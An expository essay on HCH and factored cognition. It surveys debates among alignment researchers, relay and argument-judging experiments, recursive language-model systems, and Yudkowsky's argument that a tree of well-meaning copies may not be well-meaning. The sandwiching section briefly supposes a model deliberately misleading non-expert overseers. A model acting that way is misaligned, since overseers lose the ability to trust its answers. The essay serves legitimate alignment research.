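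The definition of HCH doesn't require this loss. A bilingual copy who receives a sentence can translate it in less than a minute. Christiano wanted to break up even short sentences for security, hoping that a copy who sees only very simple messages would be hard to manipulate. An HCH without that restriction keeps every tacit skill that a single copy can use in the time it has, but still loses skills that need longer. Translating a novel, for example, takes months, and a good translator develops a feel for the narrator's voice that affects thousands of small choices. A tree can give each copy a paragraph and a style guide, but the guide can only contain what somebody managed to put into words.

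Christiano thought the key issue with the impoverished overseer was whether it remains "universal", meaning that groups with enough copies could be as smart as you like, instead of getting stuck at some level. He said such a group would never solve some problems that individual people can solve, because it lacks their knowledge or expertise. This might be acceptable if the group can work out how to learn from the world, including from human experts. For example, a group that doesn't know French could study French texts or hire a translator.

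If a group like this were universal, you could write down a person's answers to all of the simple questions in one giant table, throw away the person, and produce arbitrarily sophisticated reasoning by looking things up in the table often enough. Christiano pointed out that some table of this kind must exist if people are universal at all, since it could include every question that a person can articulate in a lifetime. It is much less clear whether a small one exists, and he thought that finding one would probably take a better understanding of intelligence. He also thought that if amplification does work, it is about equally likely to rest on a core of reasoning that we understand or on a messy one learned from people.

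Christiano's answer to the translation example is that losing French is tolerable if general reasoning survives and the system can learn French again. A closed tree that consults only copies of H has no French texts to study, so developers would have to give the copies a library or some other contact with the world. The example becomes more serious if scientists choose promising questions using judgment that, like f, they can exercise but not explain. If exercising that judgment also takes longer than one node's time, breaking it down would damage the general reasoning that was supposed to make up for the other losses.

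### The evidence from companies

Wentworth thinks people are bad at dividing up intellectual work, and that we already know this because companies try it every day. In 2022 he returned to his comparison of HCH with a bureaucracy and said this would be obvious to anyone who had worked for a few years at a technology company with more than a dozen people. He presented the claim as a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions, not a considered judgment, though he defended much of it in the discussion that followed.

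Wentworth rejects the obvious reply that bureaucracies fail because the people in them are pursuing their own careers. Most of the bureaucrats he has met are decent people honestly trying to help. He has also worked at startups of about 20 people where hardly anyone tried to take credit for other people's work, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. Some large organisations, such as government intelligence agencies, exist to answer the questions of a person at the top, much like HCH, and in his experience they work no better than the rest.

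Wentworth's explanation is that good interfaces are scarce. An interface is the boundary between two parts of a job, along with whatever has to pass across it. When the boundary is in the right place, the people on each side need to know little about the other side. People rarely find such boundaries, and most of those that companies use were discovered long ago. Even when a boss describes the entire problem without dividing it, the staff may solve the wrong one. He says this happens constantly in software engineering, because a written description only approximates what the boss had in mind.

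An engineer who commented on Wentworth's argument said that ten people can design a better and more complicated device than any one of them could. But in the engineer's experience, they have to keep explaining things to each other until their knowledge overlaps heavily, because "all abstractions are leaky". An abstraction is a simplified description of a component that lets others use it without knowing how it works, and it leaks when the details it hides turn out to matter. The engineer would work on algorithms, signal strength, lasers, programmable chips and the customer's requirements on a single project, without being especially good at any of them. Sometimes the best fix for a laser problem was a different algorithm, or a chip problem disappeared once someone realised that the customer needed something slightly different. The engineer said the project would collapse if those ten people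 were replaced with a hundred who each spent a tenth of the time.

Another sceptic compared ordinary teamwork to a meeting where you sit quietly until someone suggests an idea you tried last week, then immediately say that it doesn't work. In factored cognition, you present your report and leave, so you aren't there when the idea comes up.

Large projects do get divided successfully. In *How to partition teams to move fast?*, a discussion about organising engineers, one participant points out that anyone who wants to direct more than ten people has to split things up somehow. Early SpaceX split its rockets into structures, avionics, propulsion and launch, and builders have separate contractors for foundations, plumbing and electrical work. The other side concedes that teams can grow if they let only a little information pass between them, but says this makes them much less efficient. Defenders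 of factored cognition also point to chip factories with billions of components and to the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code.

These examples show that some very complicated work can be divided, but not that it can be divided into pieces as short as HCH needs, because the head of propulsion at a rocket company stays for years and talks to the head of structures. Wentworth draws the same distinction in reply to a commenter who noted that nearly all of the most valuable startups have more than 100 employees. A group of a hundred people can always match any one of its members by letting that person do the whole job alone. Factored cognition doesn't allow this, since nobody in the tree may do a large share of the work.

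The commenter also made the more modest point that adding people usually helps, even if each one adds less than the last. Another participant estimated from a handful of mostly software projects that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size, so that 100 people are ten times as fast as one. That would be an expensive way for a company to speed up, but labour costs nothing in HCH, and at that rate a thousandfold improvement would take only a million copies. To show that HCH would be incompetent, a critic therefore needs evidence that returns stop at some point or turn negative, not just that they diminish.

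### Copies who work for free

Wei Dai, who is himself sceptical of HCH, thought that Wentworth was relying too heavily on the comparison with companies. Real employees cost money and have different interests. Economists use those differing interests to explain why firms exist and why markets waste resources. If everyone in their models wants the same thing, most of the waste disappears, and it becomes hard to explain why large hierarchical firms exist. A tree of copies comes much closer to wanting the same thing than any company does.

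Wentworth had studied the same theories but drew a different lesson. He thinks a large part of the difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which people's work contributed to a result. Economists usually treat this as a matter of incentives, since people want to be paid for their contributions. But a company also needs the information to decide what to do next, and would need it even if nobody cared about money. Prices also provide both incentives and information. A high price for steel encourages people to save steel, and every builder can learn from it that someone else has a better use for the steel. Builders would want to know this even if everyone shared a single goal.

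Another participant supported this with an example from a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. Then they replaced the rules with a tax of one dollar per "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. Although they all trusted each other to report honestly, the tax still saved them a great deal of argument, because each person could see from it how bad a risk would be for the others.

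Wei Dai replied that HCH has unlimited labour, so it can work such things out the long way. But a price can also allocate time, which is scarce near the top of HCH. The top copy may have only fifteen minutes, and the copies just below are equally short of time. Thousands of copies further down may have found something that seems important to them. Somebody has to decide which findings are worth a minute of the top copy's time. That decision depends on what all the other copies have found, so adding copies at the bottom makes it harder.

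Shah gave several reasons why HCH might do better than a bureaucracy:

- Typical employees aren't aligned with the goals of their organisation. Identical copies should at least have less office politics.
- An organisation has to teach its procedures to every new employee, but a system that reuses one model pays that cost once. It can therefore afford much more sophisticated procedures.
- After 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions per agent, the system approximates a bureaucracy of 2^100 agents. An organisation that size could use strategies that no human institution has ever been able to try.

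Wentworth accepted the argument about procedures, but said that if so much depended on it, proponents should make it central to their proposals and test it on people soon. The argument applies at least as well to ideal HCH as to a trained model. If H spends a year learning how to divide problems and write clear messages, every node starts with that year of practice. But H can't learn in advance how to divide a kind of problem nobody has seen before.

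He was less impressed by the number of agents. Bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and he saw no reason to expect the trend to reverse at some enormous size. Shah agreed that size only helps if a larger group does at least slightly better than a smaller one at each stage, but his other reasons and the success of small teams made him think it would. Shah used the figure of 2^100 agents mostly to warn against trusting intuitions about what such a tree could never do, like matching the mathematician Ramanujan. That warning is fair, because nobody has any experience of 2^100 people cooperating, which makes confident predictions in either direction suspect.

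Shah also imagined a group of copies of himself and felt "pretty great" about it, provided they had time to develop their procedures. Wentworth, by contrast, expected a group of his own copies to politely refuse to take part in HCH. Left to organise themselves, they would form small teams that worked in person, with forums and rewards for solving problems, and he thought they would do well. He objects to HCH's tree structure more than to the use of copies. Strong HCH is closer to the group he describes, because a pointer to a running copy lets people hold a conversation, and H can be a whole team. But the copies would have to build and maintain this society themselves by passing pointers to one another, and none of them would remain in it for longer than a node's allotted time.

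The main sources of trouble in companies carry over to HCH to different degrees:

| Trouble in companies | With copies who work for free |
|---|---|
| Employees want different things | Mostly gone, though a copy may still defend a mistaken answer |
| Coordinators are expensive | Gone |
| New staff need training | Gone for anything H learned before the copying |
| Someone holds a relevant fact but isn't consulted | Reduced, since copies can check every finding against every decision, if the connection is visible from those two alone |
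| Explaining a problem takes longer than solving it | Remains, because a copy who knows something still has to explain it to one who doesn't |
| Nobody can find a good way to divide the problem | Remains, though copies can try many ways |
| The boss can't tell good work from bad | Remains |

The fourth row partly answers the engineer. With 1,000 reports and 1,000 design decisions, a million copies could each read one report and one decision and say whether the report affects the decision. That would catch the idea that somebody tried last week. It wouldn't reliably catch a case where the customer's real needs become clear only to someone who understands the laser, the chip and the algorithm together. The row about explanations matters because each copy has so little time. Shah thought it would be hard for a copy of him who knew an answer to explain it to one who didn't. Ought's relay experiment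 later tested this difficulty with real people.

### Telling a good answer from a bad one

Wentworth considers only the problem in the last row of the table impossible to fix by adding labour. Suppose H doesn't know enough about a subject to tell a real expert from a prestigious fake. H could ask someone else to choose the expert, but then H has to recognise who is good at choosing experts, and probably can't do that either. Delegating that choice as well leads to the same problem, however many times H does it.

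A commenter who was more hopeful about HCH suggested that the top copy pass a difficult question on undivided to a scientific community within the tree, where many teams would try different approaches, criticise each other and mostly fail. More than 99% of the work in HCH could go into this kind of checking. A company can't afford that, and neither can developers who have to train a system at a competitive cost, so the commenter thought that Wentworth's argument worked better against iterated amplification than against HCH itself.

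Wentworth answered that the checking only helps if H knows how to organise it. Whenever someone names a problem with HCH, its defenders reply that the people inside could do something to prevent it, and he suspected that these replies added up to a giant unwritten list of things that H must get right. If nobody can write down the list beforehand, he didn't see how access to HCH would help. You can't tell from watching the tree at work that it has overlooked a question unless you already know the question. The commenter replied that of course there was such a list, and that people were put into the system because nobody could write it out. The commenter thought a carefully chosen team with a couple of weeks and its own HCH would probably find whatever was needed.

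Wentworth's argument is strongest where a bad answer looks just like a good one. In mathematics, copies can often tell the difference, because a copy who could never have found a proof can still check one line of it, and enough copies can check every line. Contracts are harder to check. A clause can look fine to everyone who lacks legal training and still cost the owner a fortune in a dispute ten years later, so ten thousand copies of her could review it and all approve it.

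He admitted that the same argument applies to a person thinking alone, who can't notice an overlooked question by watching their own thoughts. He would therefore prefer to simulate one long period of reflection, which would do about as well as we would have done anyway. He also wants a reason to believe that any departure from it, such as cutting the thinking into short pieces, doesn't make oversights more likely. The commenter didn't claim that HCH could solve every kind of problem, but expected a cautious H to admit when a problem was beyond them and offer some advice on how to proceed. That would be a safe way to fail, as long as some copy notices that the problem is beyond H.

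## Experiments on splitting up thinking

To get good answers from the tree, H has to divide a question well and recognise which replies to trust. Since 2018, researchers have tested these skills in people and language models, usually one skill at a time. It matters who divides the question in each experiment, because a group that can solve a problem someone else has split up may still be bad at splitting one up itself.

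### A relay of programmers

If every copy passes all of her work to a single successor, the tree becomes a single chain. Ought tried this with people from September to November 2018. The players worked on problems from Project Euler, a website that checks answers automatically and whose problems require some mathematics and a short computer program. Each player had ten minutes. The first saw only the problem, and wrote notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. Then a new player read what was there and continued the work.

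In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans report that 103 volunteer programmers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, or about 288 ten-minute turns. That is an average of 72 minutes per problem, about as long as a player working alone would have needed (20 to 90 minutes). But 15 of the relays had five players or fewer, so they ended after 50 minutes or less. Ought also didn't run a rigorous comparison with people working alone, and Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working alone.

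Some relays went well. On a problem called Prize Strings, players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer in three attempts. On another, A Scoop of Blancmange, their answer after 13 attempts was off by only a hundred-millionth. The longest relay had 41 players and failed, probably in part because of one line of code. The program had to keep track of which digits a number contained, and this line recorded the first digit as missing. Every later player inherited the bug and couldn't learn the problem and the program well enough in ten minutes to find it.

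One player wrote that the game felt like returning to your own old project without good notes. On some problems the player found a ten-page document with no clear next step and spent the whole turn reading it. The best turns began with a definite task. For example, a problem about primes needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and the player could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

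This is mildly encouraging for HCH, because a copy in weak HCH always gets a question of her own and never has to take over the whole project. It also shows that the copy above her must first notice that a fast prime test is needed and ask for it. Extra copies would help with the bug too. If someone had written down what each line of the program was for, 100 copies could each have compared one line with its description, and a line that drops the first digit would have stood out. In the relay, checking every line would have used turns the players needed to make progress.

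A participant gave Wentworth a harsher account. As Wentworth retells it, the notes were mostly useless and people kept repeating work until one person, usually the same one, ignored the document and solved the problem in a single turn. He remembered the time limit as five minutes but wasn't sure. He thought the account roughly matched Ought's write-up. It doesn't match Prize Strings, where the players built on earlier work.

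Shah had predicted much of this in a Facebook comment before anyone played. For a problem that asks for the smallest cube for which exactly five arrangements of its digits are cubes, he expected a relay to take more than 50 times as long as he would take alone. If he needed five hours, the relay would need over 250 hours, or 1,500 ten-minute turns. His intuition was that the players would never solve it unless one of them could do so alone in ten minutes, though he added that this ignored any clever strategies they might develop. He thought a 45-minute problem was much more doable, but even there he found it plausible that the fifth player would ignore the first four, see the answer and explain the method for later players to carry out.

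The relay therefore does little to settle the disagreement between Shah and Wentworth. Both expected people to struggle, and Shah was still hopeful about large groups of copies afterwards. Goldhaber also thought people couldn't conclude much about factored cognition, because the trouble could have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

Shah later said that he would have been significantly more optimistic with 30 minutes per person, even on somewhat harder problems. The time limit matters because each person spends part of their turn catching up. If that takes eight minutes, a ten-minute turn leaves two minutes for new work, while a 30-minute turn leaves 22, which is 11 times as much progress for three times the labour. An HCH whose copies each have a day could be far more efficient than the relay, unless the reading grows to fill the day, as it might on a problem as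 large as general relativity.

Notes can also do harm. In a related study that Goldhaber and Evans mention, people tried to improve how they used a tool and could pass only limited information to the next person. Those who received a theory about why the previous person's method worked could do worse, perhaps because the theory discouraged them from experimenting. Copies of H have even more reason than strangers to believe a confidently written note, because they know another copy wrote it.

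### Judging arguments one step at a time

Ought then tested whether people can evaluate an argument when each of them sees only one step. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), an expert read a whole film review and made a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." Whether or not the claim was true, the expert then wrote an argument for it, made up of subclaims that were each backed by short quotes from the review. A second expert chose quotes to rebut the argument.

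The judges hadn't read the review. Some saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim and its quotes, and estimated how likely the subclaim was. The group accepted the main claim only if every step passed. Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims, using 2,722 judgments. At least four people judged each step.

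They disagreed a lot, so the results depend on how Ought combined their estimates. One option is to take the middle estimate for each step, and a stricter one is to listen to the most sceptical judge. Ought looked for the settings that accepted as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true:

| What the judges saw | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | All claims classified correctly |
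|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 2 | 8% | 55% |
| The claim and quotes | 9 of 11 | 36% | 65% |
| One step of the argument with subclaims | 10 of 11 | 42% | 69% |

Someone who rejected every claim would be right about half the time, so the arguments gave the judges some information. But Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, which inflates the results. With subclaims, the best setting effectively used only the most sceptical judge's estimate, and passed a step if that judge gave it at least a 23% chance. A more ordinary rule took the estimate a quarter of the way up from the lowest and required it to exceed 50%. Under that rule, the group classified only 59% of the claims correctly, and four in ten of the claims it accepted were false.

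Adding subclaims made almost no difference. With subclaims, the judges accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim than with quotes alone, even though some of them had more text to read. The case for HCH depends on extra levels helping, and this experiment was too small to show whether they do.

The mistakes are more informative than the percentages. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The quotes in its favour were "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, which a reader of the whole review could tell from scattered details, such as one of them having graduated from college. The second expert couldn't fit enough of these details into a 200-character rebuttal. Ought describes the general pattern with probabilities. If S is the claim, q the quote and t the whole text, then P(S | q) is above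 0.6 while P(S | q, t) is below 0.1. In such cases, the group gets the wrong answer even though the quote is accurate and each judge reasons sensibly from it.

HCH would handle this case better, because H can ask questions. A copy who wasn't sure what "kids" meant could ask how old the activists are, and another copy could look through the review for their ages. Ought's judges had only the quotes the experts had picked.

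Another mistake would be harder for HCH to avoid, because a copy of H can ask for missing evidence only if she notices that it's missing. An expert claimed that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history. The judges didn't notice that nothing tied the excitement to the film's politics, and no quote could show them that this evidence was missing. Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims that the group accepted under the more ordinary rule.

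The group also rejected 12 true claims. The experts' own mistakes contributed in eight cases, and in some the evidence was too indirect for a short argument. For example, one review praised a film by describing its scenes at length, and no single sentence conveyed much about the film's quality. A copy of H could read that whole paragraph, but she couldn't read a whole 500-page novel to get an impression that builds up over its length.

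The rule that every step must pass would be much harder to meet in longer arguments. Suppose judges wrongly reject a sound step 10% of the time, independently of one another. A sound argument with four steps then passes 66% of the time, and one with 40 steps passes 1.5% of the time. An HCH that checked every step of a deep argument would need a way to correct the checkers' mistakes.

### When people divide the problem in advance

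Models can work through far more steps than volunteers can, but in the early experiments researchers gave them a good way to split up the tasks. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) trained small models on five artificial tasks, including finding the distance between two points in a network and adding up a function's values over many inputs. In another task, the model received a rule that sends each of 64 numbers to another, and had to work out where a number ends up after up to 64 applications of the rule. This task is easy to split because you can find the result of 40 applications by asking where the first 20 lead, and then where another 20 lead from there.

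Christiano and colleagues used a hand-written program as H instead of a human, and it split each question and combined the replies. The model at first answered the subquestions at random. It then learned to answer the questions that H could answer without help. This let H answer slightly harder questions correctly, and the model learned from those answers in turn. It eventually learned all five tasks with at most a modest slowdown compared with a model trained on the correct answers. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while learning how H splits questions took only tens of thousands.

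This shows that iterated amplification can build up a skill without anyone supplying the final answers. But it provides little evidence about HCH, because the programmers already knew a working way to divide the tasks. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged this, adding that their results "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". Wentworth has made the same complaint about successes achieved by picking tasks that are easy to divide and writing the division into the program.

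A much larger experiment seven years later also relied on people to divide up the task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In an earlier test, leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate dropped to zero with more disks.

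Meyerson and colleagues had a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, make one move per call. The prompt contained the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned its move and the new position, which the system passed to the next call. To catch errors, the system asked for the same move several times and accepted the first answer to lead every other by three votes. It also discarded replies that were very long or badly formatted, since these were more likely to be wrong. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

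Suppose the model gives the right move with probability p, and otherwise always gives the same wrong move. If the system keeps voting until one move leads by k votes, it chooses the right move with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). With p = 0.99 and a single vote per move, the chance of finishing the puzzle without an error is effectively zero. Requiring a lead of three votes raises it to 34%, and a lead of four raises it to 99%. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per move.

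The same formulas imply that very short pieces work best. A call that had to produce 1,000 moves would almost never get them all right, so the system would waste most of its samples. At 99% accuracy per move, the job would cost about 23,000 times as much as with one move per call. The position of the disks contains everything a newcomer needs to know about the previous half million moves. The relay players had no such summary of their problem, which may be why having so little time hurt them.

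For an ideal HCH, the experiment supports the claim that workers with almost no memory can carry out an enormous computation if the work is divided perfectly. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately tested how well models follow a plan, not whether they can devise one. They noted that models usually suggested the same strategy without being given it, but the puzzle is famous and has a published solution.

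The error correction may not carry over to HCH either. Voting works only if mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. If H always responds to a given message in the same way, asking 1,000 copies gives the same answer 1,000 times. Even the model's mistakes weren't fully independent. When the system kept long and badly formatted replies, the first two votes were both wrong far more often than chance would explain, and one difficult move took 18 rounds to settle. H can partly get around this by asking for the same result in different ways, such as asking for an estimate of 350 × 5,000 to check an exact product, but this doesn't help with a mistaken belief that affects every method H would think of.

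### When the model chooses the division

More recent systems let the model decide how to split up the work. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) built a system for answering questions about texts too long for a model to read in one go. The system stores the text outside the model and at first shows the model little more than the text's length and opening words. The model then writes short programs to search the text, cut it up and send pieces to other models. For example, it can write a loop that asks another model about each of 1,000 passages and saves the replies. This resembles strong HCH, where a copy can pass along a pointer to a book without reading it.

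GPT-5 did the top-level work, and a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, answered the subquestions. The table gives GPT-5's scores out of 100 when it worked alone, with the stored text but no helpers (depth 0), with helpers (depth 1), and with helpers who could call further helpers (depths 2 and 3):

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a large body of code | 24 | 58 | 62 | 66 | 58 |
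| Questions that draw on several of 1,000 documents | 0 | 88 | 91.3 | 92 | 92 |
| Totals that depend on almost every line of a text | 44 | 36 | 56 | 56.5 | 58 |
| Lists that depend on almost every pair of entries | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58 | 65.5 | 76 |

On the first two tasks, storing the text outside the model accounts for most of the improvement. GPT-5 alone ran into its length limit, which the document collections far exceeded. Helpers added only a few points, and adding a third level lowered the code score to what it was without helpers. A coding agent that kept the documents in a file scored 94 on the second task, more than any version of the recursive system.

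Helpers mattered more when the model had to make many separate judgments. On the totals task, GPT-5 with stored text but no helpers did worse than GPT-5 alone, and adding helpers raised its score by 20 points. On the pairs task, each further level improved the result. A rival system that summarised the text as it went scored 0.1 on pairs, because summaries drop details needed for later comparisons. These results fit Cotra's house-hunting example, where each clone checks a single feature, but the samples were small, with 50 questions in the totals task and 20 in the pairs task.

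A second model, Qwen3-Coder, did worse at dividing tasks. Helpers raised its score on totals from 43.5 to 48 but lowered its score on code from 66 to 56. In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) repeated part of the work with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One level of helpers improved accuracy on the complex task, but adding a second level lowered it. When the task was to look up a simple fact, using the system at all lowered accuracy. Deeper recursion also took much longer, in one comparison 344.5 seconds instead of 3.6.

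The loss of accuracy matters for HCH, but the slowdown doesn't, because HCH puts no limit on labour or time. Zhang and colleagues found that a second level of helpers clearly improved GPT-5's scores on two of the four tasks and barely changed them on the other two, so Wang's result doesn't apply to recursion in general, but it does show that extra levels can reduce accuracy when the model uses them badly. H can delegate at every level of HCH, and if he delegates questions he could answer himself, each handover is another chance to lose accuracy.

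Practice at splitting up tasks seems to help. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 examples of a larger model splitting up tasks from unrelated subjects. They focused on the top-level work because they thought answering a subquestion well takes roughly the same skills as general reasoning. The small model's scores as a recursive system improved by a median of 28%. This offers some support for Shah's argument that copies could share extensive training in how to work together, but it is far from showing that H could learn to divide a kind of problem nobody has seen before.

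These systems also let the top-level model do more than weak HCH would allow. It can run programs over the whole text and combine thousands of replies without reading them one by one. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement that is close to weak HCH. The model opens a separate workspace for each subproblem, sees only that workspace while solving it, and passes back only the answer.

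### Sandwiching

Cotra's sandwiching proposal divides up knowledge among participants instead of work. Non-experts work with a model, and researchers score them against experts. Wentworth predicted that such experiments would disappoint, because businesses run versions of them all the time. In his experience, a product designer who is also a fluent programmer does much better than a designer working with an engineer. He has seen something similar with mortgages, where a customer who understands them will probably get a better one than a customer who relies on a salesman, even a well-meaning one.

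One commenter replied that sandwiching isn't really a test of splitting, because the non-experts can use any method they like while researchers hold back the correct answers and see how well they do. Another thought that Wentworth's examples mostly show how little two people can tell each other, and expected AI to follow a different course, as in chess, where people were first better than machines, then people and machines together beat either alone, and eventually the people only got in the way.

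In the experiment that a later defender of iterated amplification relied on, non-experts successfully supervised a stronger model, which was a better result than Wentworth predicted. But their AI assistants had some expertise, so the non-experts had more help than Wentworth's business owner. They were more like an owner who also has a second, less experienced lawyer. One such success is also consistent with his 80% forecast, which was about solving the problem across many domains.

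A success in sandwiching is weak evidence about HCH, because the model brings in knowledge that no copy of H has. To make the experiment resemble HCH, researchers would have to replace the model with more non-experts. A failure could be more informative, depending on its cause. If the non-experts fail because they can't tell a good answer from a convincing bad one, H will have the same trouble with replies from copies who have studied a subject he hasn't. If they fail because the model is deliberately misleading them, an HCH made of cooperative copies may do better.

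### Strangers, small trees and models

None of these experiments ran a real HCH, and the differences could make HCH look better or worse than it is. The relay makes it look worse in one respect, because the players were strangers who had to decipher each other's notes and coding habits. Copies of H would share the same shorthand and know what the others were likely to have tried. Shah expected it to be much easier to explain something to a copy of himself than to a stranger, though still hard.

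But strangers also know different things. A relay with 40 players might include someone who recognises the problem at once, as in the story Wentworth heard. If H doesn't recognise it, none of his copies will. Strangers also make different mistakes, which is why letting the most sceptical judge decide worked best on the film reviews. Copies of a single judge would disagree less, so Ought's results would be less erratic, but the copies would also tend to miss the same gaps in an argument. Making H a team of varied people would recover some of the benefit of using strangers.

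Most of the volunteers had little practice. Goldhaber and Evans thought that relay players might improve as they developed strategies, and Ought suspected that its judges didn't always understand the task. H could train for years before anyone copied him, which also counts in HCH's favour.

The trees in these experiments were tiny. The longest relay had 41 turns, the film arguments averaged about four steps, and the recursive models stopped at three levels. A vast tree could use millions of copies to tidy notes, test rival approaches and look for bugs. A participant in a later discussion didn't expect small groups to solve hard textbook exercises without further tricks, and doubted that Ought had expected it either. From early on, Ought had talked about larger trees, automatic ways of splitting questions, and saving strategies for reuse. This participant thought that Ought looked for experiments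 whose success would support a case for safety, and that their failure therefore doesn't rule out factored cognition.

Experiments on small trees can also miss problems, because a mistake too rare to appear in a 41-turn relay would happen many times in a tree of a billion copies. So whether size helps or hurts HCH depends on whether the copies fix errors faster than they make them. Meyerson and colleagues showed that this is possible for a puzzle in which the right answer wins the vote at every step.

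The experiments with language models are only a limited guide to how people would do. GPT-5 can take in about 272,000 tokens at once, or roughly 200,000 words. Someone with 15 minutes, reading 250 words a minute, can read 3,750 words, with no time left to think about them. A tree of people would have to cut the same text into many more pieces, so the recursive models probably make HCH look better than it is at handling long documents. But people might delegate better than these models did. Most of the models had not been trained to delegate, and a sensible person might have seen that Wang's simple lookups didn't need helpers.

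The choice of tasks also favours HCH. Researchers needed to score the answers, so they picked puzzles with known solutions and texts that an expert could read in full. A tree that does well on these might still fail Yudkowsky's test of inventing a new branch of mathematics, where nobody knows the right subquestions in advance.

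## Whether a tree of well-meaning people is itself well-meaning

Suppose that hard thinking does split into short pieces, and that HCH can answer questions far beyond any single copy of H. Each copy is honest and wants to help, so it seems natural to expect the same of the tree. Yudkowsky's main objection to Christiano's approach is that this doesn't follow. His argument has four steps:

1. A person's good intentions affect only what the person understands. A courier who doesn't know that a parcel contains a bomb will deliver it with the best of intentions.
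2. Each copy in HCH sees one question for a short time, so there may be no copy who sees which actions will have which consequences, and why.
3. If HCH solves a problem that no copy understands, the understanding belongs to the tree as a whole.
4. The copies' good intentions then have no obvious way to influence what the tree does with that understanding.

Yudkowsky concludes that the case for the tree's safety needs a premise beyond its members' good intentions, though he doesn't claim that the tree must be harmful. He didn't know which premise Christiano had in mind.

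He borrowed his illustration from the philosopher John Searle. In Searle's Chinese Room, a person who speaks only English follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols and produces fluent replies in Chinese. Searle used the story to argue that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Yudkowsky thinks the whole room can understand Chinese even though the person inside doesn't, and in that case the person's own preferences don't affect the replies. If the room orders dinner, for example, the choice of dish doesn't depend on the person's tastes.

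Yudkowsky once pressed Christiano to describe what a large amplified group would look like before a model learned to imitate it. Yudkowsky recalls Christiano describing people who live for a single day and pass around other people's phone numbers, while nobody has any idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", a name Christiano seemed to find amusing but perhaps not inappropriate.

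Some good properties pass from the parts to the whole. In the multiplication example, a rule of arithmetic guaranteed that correct parts gave a correct total. Nobody knows a similar rule for harmlessness. The right answer to "How much of this sedative puts an adult to sleep?" is the same whether the original request came from a surgeon or a kidnapper, and a copy who sees only that question can't tell which.

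### Understanding the work or just doing it

The argument leads to a dilemma about where HCH's ability comes from. If at least one copy understands each important decision, the copies' good intentions can guide those decisions, but the tree may be too weak, because it can only use ideas that a person can absorb in a node's allotted time. Yudkowsky chose his test case, inventing Hessian-free optimization, to show how tight this limit could be. If the copies instead carry out steps of a program that none of them understands, HCH can be as capable as the program, but it then has the program's goals, which could be anything.

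Wentworth describes an extreme version of the second case, in which each copy acts as a transistor, one of the switches in a computer chip. A copy's job might be to reply "1" if both messages she receives are "1", and "0" otherwise. If enough copies are arranged like a computer's circuits and given the program of a very capable AI, HCH will do whatever that AI would do. Wentworth called this entirely useless for alignment. The copies contribute only slow labour, so the developers would need a safe program before they started.

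The commenter he was answering preferred the word "risky" to "useless", since people who expect AI to end in disaster anyway have more reason to gamble. The same commenter had cited the immune system as a case where dividing up a problem works, because the body makes billions of unintelligent immune cells a day that together protect it. Immune cells do serve a whole they know nothing about. But they still cause allergies, even after a very long period of natural selection against bodies they failed to protect, and no comparable process has shaped the behaviour of a tree of copies.

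A tree small enough to picture couldn't get much of its ability this way. If each of the 1.1 billion copies in cousin_it's tree carries out 1,000 steps of a program by hand in her day, the tree will complete about a trillion steps, which an ordinary processor core does in roughly five minutes. If Christiano is right that such a tree could work out general relativity, it will be because the copies understand much of what they are doing. The dilemma is more serious for the ideal HCH, which has no limit on its size.

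### What an unlimited tree can compute

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger worked out how powerful ideal HCH is, using a method researchers had earlier applied to debate. A complexity class is a set of problems that need similar amounts of time or memory as the questions get longer. For a question n characters long, a program takes polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³, and exponential time if the number grows like 2ⁿ. When n is 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

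Hubinger replaced H with a polynomial-time program that can consult a perfectly trained model, then asked which problems the model would always get right if H followed the best possible strategy. His proofs use a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a long tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a short table of rules. Each copy of H receives the current contents of the tape in a message, carries out one step, and sends the new contents to another copy. When the machine stops, the copies pass the result back up to the top. The tape must fit into a message, which limits weak HCH to problems that need a polynomial amount of memory.

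In a follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, Hubinger got around this limit by having the copies ask about one symbol at a time. To work out what the machine is doing at step 1,000,000, a copy only needs to ask what state it was in at step 999,999, which symbol was under the head, and which symbols were on either side. The copies who receive these questions ask about step 999,998, and so on back to the start, where every copy knows what the tape looks like. The tape may be too long to write out, but a step number with 30 digits fits in a message. A commenter on the first post had sketched much the same proof. Strong HCH doesn't need this trick, because a message can contain a pointer to a tape of any length.

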